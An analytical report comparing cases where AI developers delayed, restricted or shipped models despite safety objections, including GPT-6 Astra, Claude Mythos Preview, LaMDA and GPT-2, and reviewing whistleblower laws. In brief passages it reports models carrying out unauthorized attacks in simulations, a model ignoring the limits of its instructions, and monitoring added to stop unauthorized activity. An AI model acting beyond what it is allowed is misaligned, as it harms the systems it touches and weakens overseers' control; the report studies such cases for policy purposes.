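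OpenAI may in effect be asking whether a new model is roughly as safe as the last one it released. That standard would prevent a sudden decline in safety, but a new model could meet it and still be unsafe if the earlier model was unsafe. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

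OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by less than four weeks over concerns about its hacking abilities. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed the abilities, but OpenAI released the model on September 3. During the delay, it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity, and planned to limit access to the model's most advanced hacking skills.

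### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of putting the model on general sale, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. The initial group included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

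Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic needed to restrict Claude Mythos. The developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A skeptic whom Marcus quotes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought it "smells overhyped", because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate.

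The UK's AI Security Institute was able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the tests could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out.

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. The organizations in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than usual, but they were also spending much more to look for them.

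These findings support a temporary restriction. If other developers' models would take about seven months to catch up, software companies could use that time to repair the most serious flaws. In practice, they had less time than that. By May, outside tests suggested that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). On June 9, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards against misuse.

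### Google's driver assistance and LaMDA

About a decade before the Tesla verdict in Miami, Google faced the same problem with inattentive drivers and gave up on driver assistance. Its self-driving team, which later became Waymo, had developed a system that could drive on highways while a person supervised. Around 2013, the team lent cars to employees for their commutes, told them to watch the road, and filmed them. The videos showed people using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the findings were "pretty scary". After the trial, the team concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

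Uber also knew that some of its safety drivers used their phones, but it kept testing with one person per car. Several differences between the companies could explain this. At Google, the people who watched the videos were also developing the product. They had no launch date to meet, and their company could afford to wait years for income from self-driving cars. Uber's managers rarely watched their videos and feared that a new chief executive would close their unit.

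Google was also cautious about chatbots at first. In 2020 two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted the public to try their chatbot. Executives refused, reportedly because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers kept working on the program, which Google renamed LaMDA, and left in 2021 to found a rival, Character.AI. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders told employees that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation more than a startup's.

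Three months later Google launched Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, over the objections of its own responsible innovation group. Bard still made things up, as LaMDA had. The biggest change was that Google now had a successful competitor, so the two decisions are some of the best evidence that competition can determine whether an objection succeeds. The fear for Google's reputation was reasonable. When a promotional video showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

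### GPT-2 and OpenAI's open-weight model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

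Many researchers called OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 excessive, and some called it a publicity stunt. By August, two students had built a copy of the full model with an estimated $50,000 of computing, so the restriction could not have lasted much longer. The critics look right now because GPT-2 is extremely weak by today's standards, but that judgment relies partly on hindsight. In February, OpenAI had little evidence either way, and it lost almost nothing by waiting because it had no products to sell.

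The argument for delay is stronger when a developer plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and modifying the model. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed such a model a week before its planned release to allow more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could, judged that the copy was still below its threshold for high risk, and released the original in August.

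The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that this was the model's second delay, and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched a strong competing model just hours before Altman's announcement. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is delaying a release to run safety tests or to catch up with a competitor.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

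Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, but OpenAI postponed the feature more than once. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's advisers on well-being opposed it in January 2026 because users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children might get access. At one stage, OpenAI's age-estimation system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults.

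OpenAI shelved the adult mode in March. By then it had decided to focus on business customers and programmers, and investors saw the feature as a risky distraction. Within days OpenAI also shut down its video generator, Sora, which the advisers' objections did not cover.

The advisers' objections may not have caused OpenAI to drop the adult mode. The company kept working on it for about two months after they objected and dropped it when its business strategy changed. Their concerns could still have made it one of the easiest products to give up.

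### Comparing the heeded and overridden warnings

| Case | Who objected | Evidence | Cost of waiting | Outside scrutiny | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's driver assistance, about 2013 | The team developing it | Videos of drivers | An early product to sell | Almost none | Google built fully driverless cars |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's researchers | Samples of its writing; no known misuse | Very little | Other researchers, often critical | Full release after nine months |
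| LaMDA, 2020–22 | Google executives | Failure to meet internal standards | Two leading engineers and a head start | Little at first | Launched as Bard in 2023 |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI's leaders | Unfinished safety tests | A few weeks | Developers waiting for it | Released in August |
| Adult mode, 2026 | OpenAI's advisers | Errors in estimating age | Possible subscriptions | Press coverage | Shelved |
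| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Thousands of software flaws | Sales of its best model | Governments and banks | Similar model on sale after nine weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Worse results than the previous model | Up to seven weeks | Intense | Successor released in November |

In every case, the company's own leaders had the power to delay or stop the release, and no outsider could have forced them to use it. Often those leaders had raised the objection themselves. By contrast, Robbie Miller at Uber and Colleen Taylor at Australia's welfare agency had to persuade executives who had not asked for their opinion. An objection probably has a better chance of succeeding if it comes from someone whose approval the release already requires. But a formal role in the process isn't enough, since Google's responsible innovation group had the job of reviewing Bard and was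 overruled.

Good evidence isn't enough to delay or stop a release either. Robodebt went ahead even though the comparison officials made beforehand was at least as clear as anything OpenAI's testers had on GPT-6.1 Astra.

The cost of waiting better separates the releases that were delayed or stopped from those that went ahead. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the next version, and Google's driver-assistance system had no customers. By contrast, the Australian government had already put Robodebt's savings in its budget, and Boeing would have owed Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training. The incentive theory predicts this pattern, but seven famous cases are far too few to confirm it, and companies chose to publicize most of them.

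### Reasons to doubt announced restraint

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful the product is. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Axios reported that companies and governments around the world were clamoring for access. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its broader pause in November. Restraint may therefore hurt a company's business less than it appears to, even if the danger is real.

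This suspicion applies less to Google's decision about driver assistance, because the company said almost nothing about it at the time. But Krafcik told the story in 2017, when it helped Waymo present its approach as safer than Tesla's.

Most of the delays were short. OpenAI and Anthropic released successors or similar models within months, and GPT-2 came out in full the same year. A short delay can be enough if the company uses it to fix the problem. OpenAI added new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra during its delay, while the changes for Bard were mainly disclaimers, stronger guardrails and a limited launch. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. OpenAI's models had caused several recent incidents during internal tests and training, and deciding not to sell a model does not prevent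 such incidents.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the harm a company avoided. If nothing bad happens after a delay, the delay may have worked or it may have been unnecessary. A competitor's product sometimes offers a rough comparison:

- OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed. Skeptics cite this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and software companies had already started making repairs.
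- Character.AI released the kind of chatbot that Google had refused to. Millions of people enjoyed it, but several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides or self-harm. Google's executives had been worried about a real type of risk, though Character.AI designed its product differently and lawsuits don't prove what caused a death.

### What it costs to stop a useful product

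Wrongly delaying a product can also hurt people. The faster drug approvals discussed earlier probably saved more years of life than people lost to unsafe drugs, and an AI model that helps doctors or programmers could have similar benefits. The harm from a delay is spread among many people who will never know what they missed, so it rarely leads to an inquiry.

Restricting Mythos Preview also kept a defensive tool from organizations outside the program. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase could use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems, but a hospital outside the program could not, though it would benefit when its suppliers repaired their software. A restricted release therefore favors large organizations, at least temporarily. Staged releases can also frustrate ordinary customers. Users complained when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, and Altman apologized, according to TechRadar's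 *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably did little harm. Customers went without a somewhat more persistent model for a few weeks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the successor's prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The model ignored the limits of its instructions, so the decision was easily justified. Google's decision is harder to assess. If its driver-assistance system would have prevented more crashes than it caused, people died because the company was cautious. The videos were good evidence that drivers stopped paying attention, but Google did not publish an estimate of the system's overall effect.

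### Laws that protect people who object

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a danger. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

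The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and the danger they report must be specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report violations of the act itself. Someone worried about poor monitoring of tests would have to guess whether a court would consider the possible harm large enough, and the harm from the attack on Hugging Face almost certainly wasn't. The act also doesn't list outside evaluators among those who can receive protected reports, so it might not help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

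The European Union's general whistleblower law has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and if someone is treated badly after making a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. But it applies only to breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who warns about a model that is dangerous but legal.

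Both laws make it safer to give a warning, and the anonymous reporting that California requires makes senior people more likely to hear it, but neither law requires them to agree. The OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring had already reached top executives, so a better channel would not have helped them much, although a formal record might have made the executives answer more carefully.

There is no good evidence yet on whether these provisions work for AI. Research on financial misconduct is moderately encouraging. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose internal reporting systems received more complaints later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. That link may partly exist because well-run companies encourage complaints.

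Financial rewards may do more than legal protection to encourage whistleblowing. In a 2010 study of large US corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those elsewhere. Whistleblowers in healthcare can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Neither the California act nor the EU law offers a reward. Rewards might work less well for AI safety, because it is easier to prove that a bill was false than to prove how a model will behave.

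California should produce the first useful figures. From January 2027, its attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports that employees at AI companies have made under the act.
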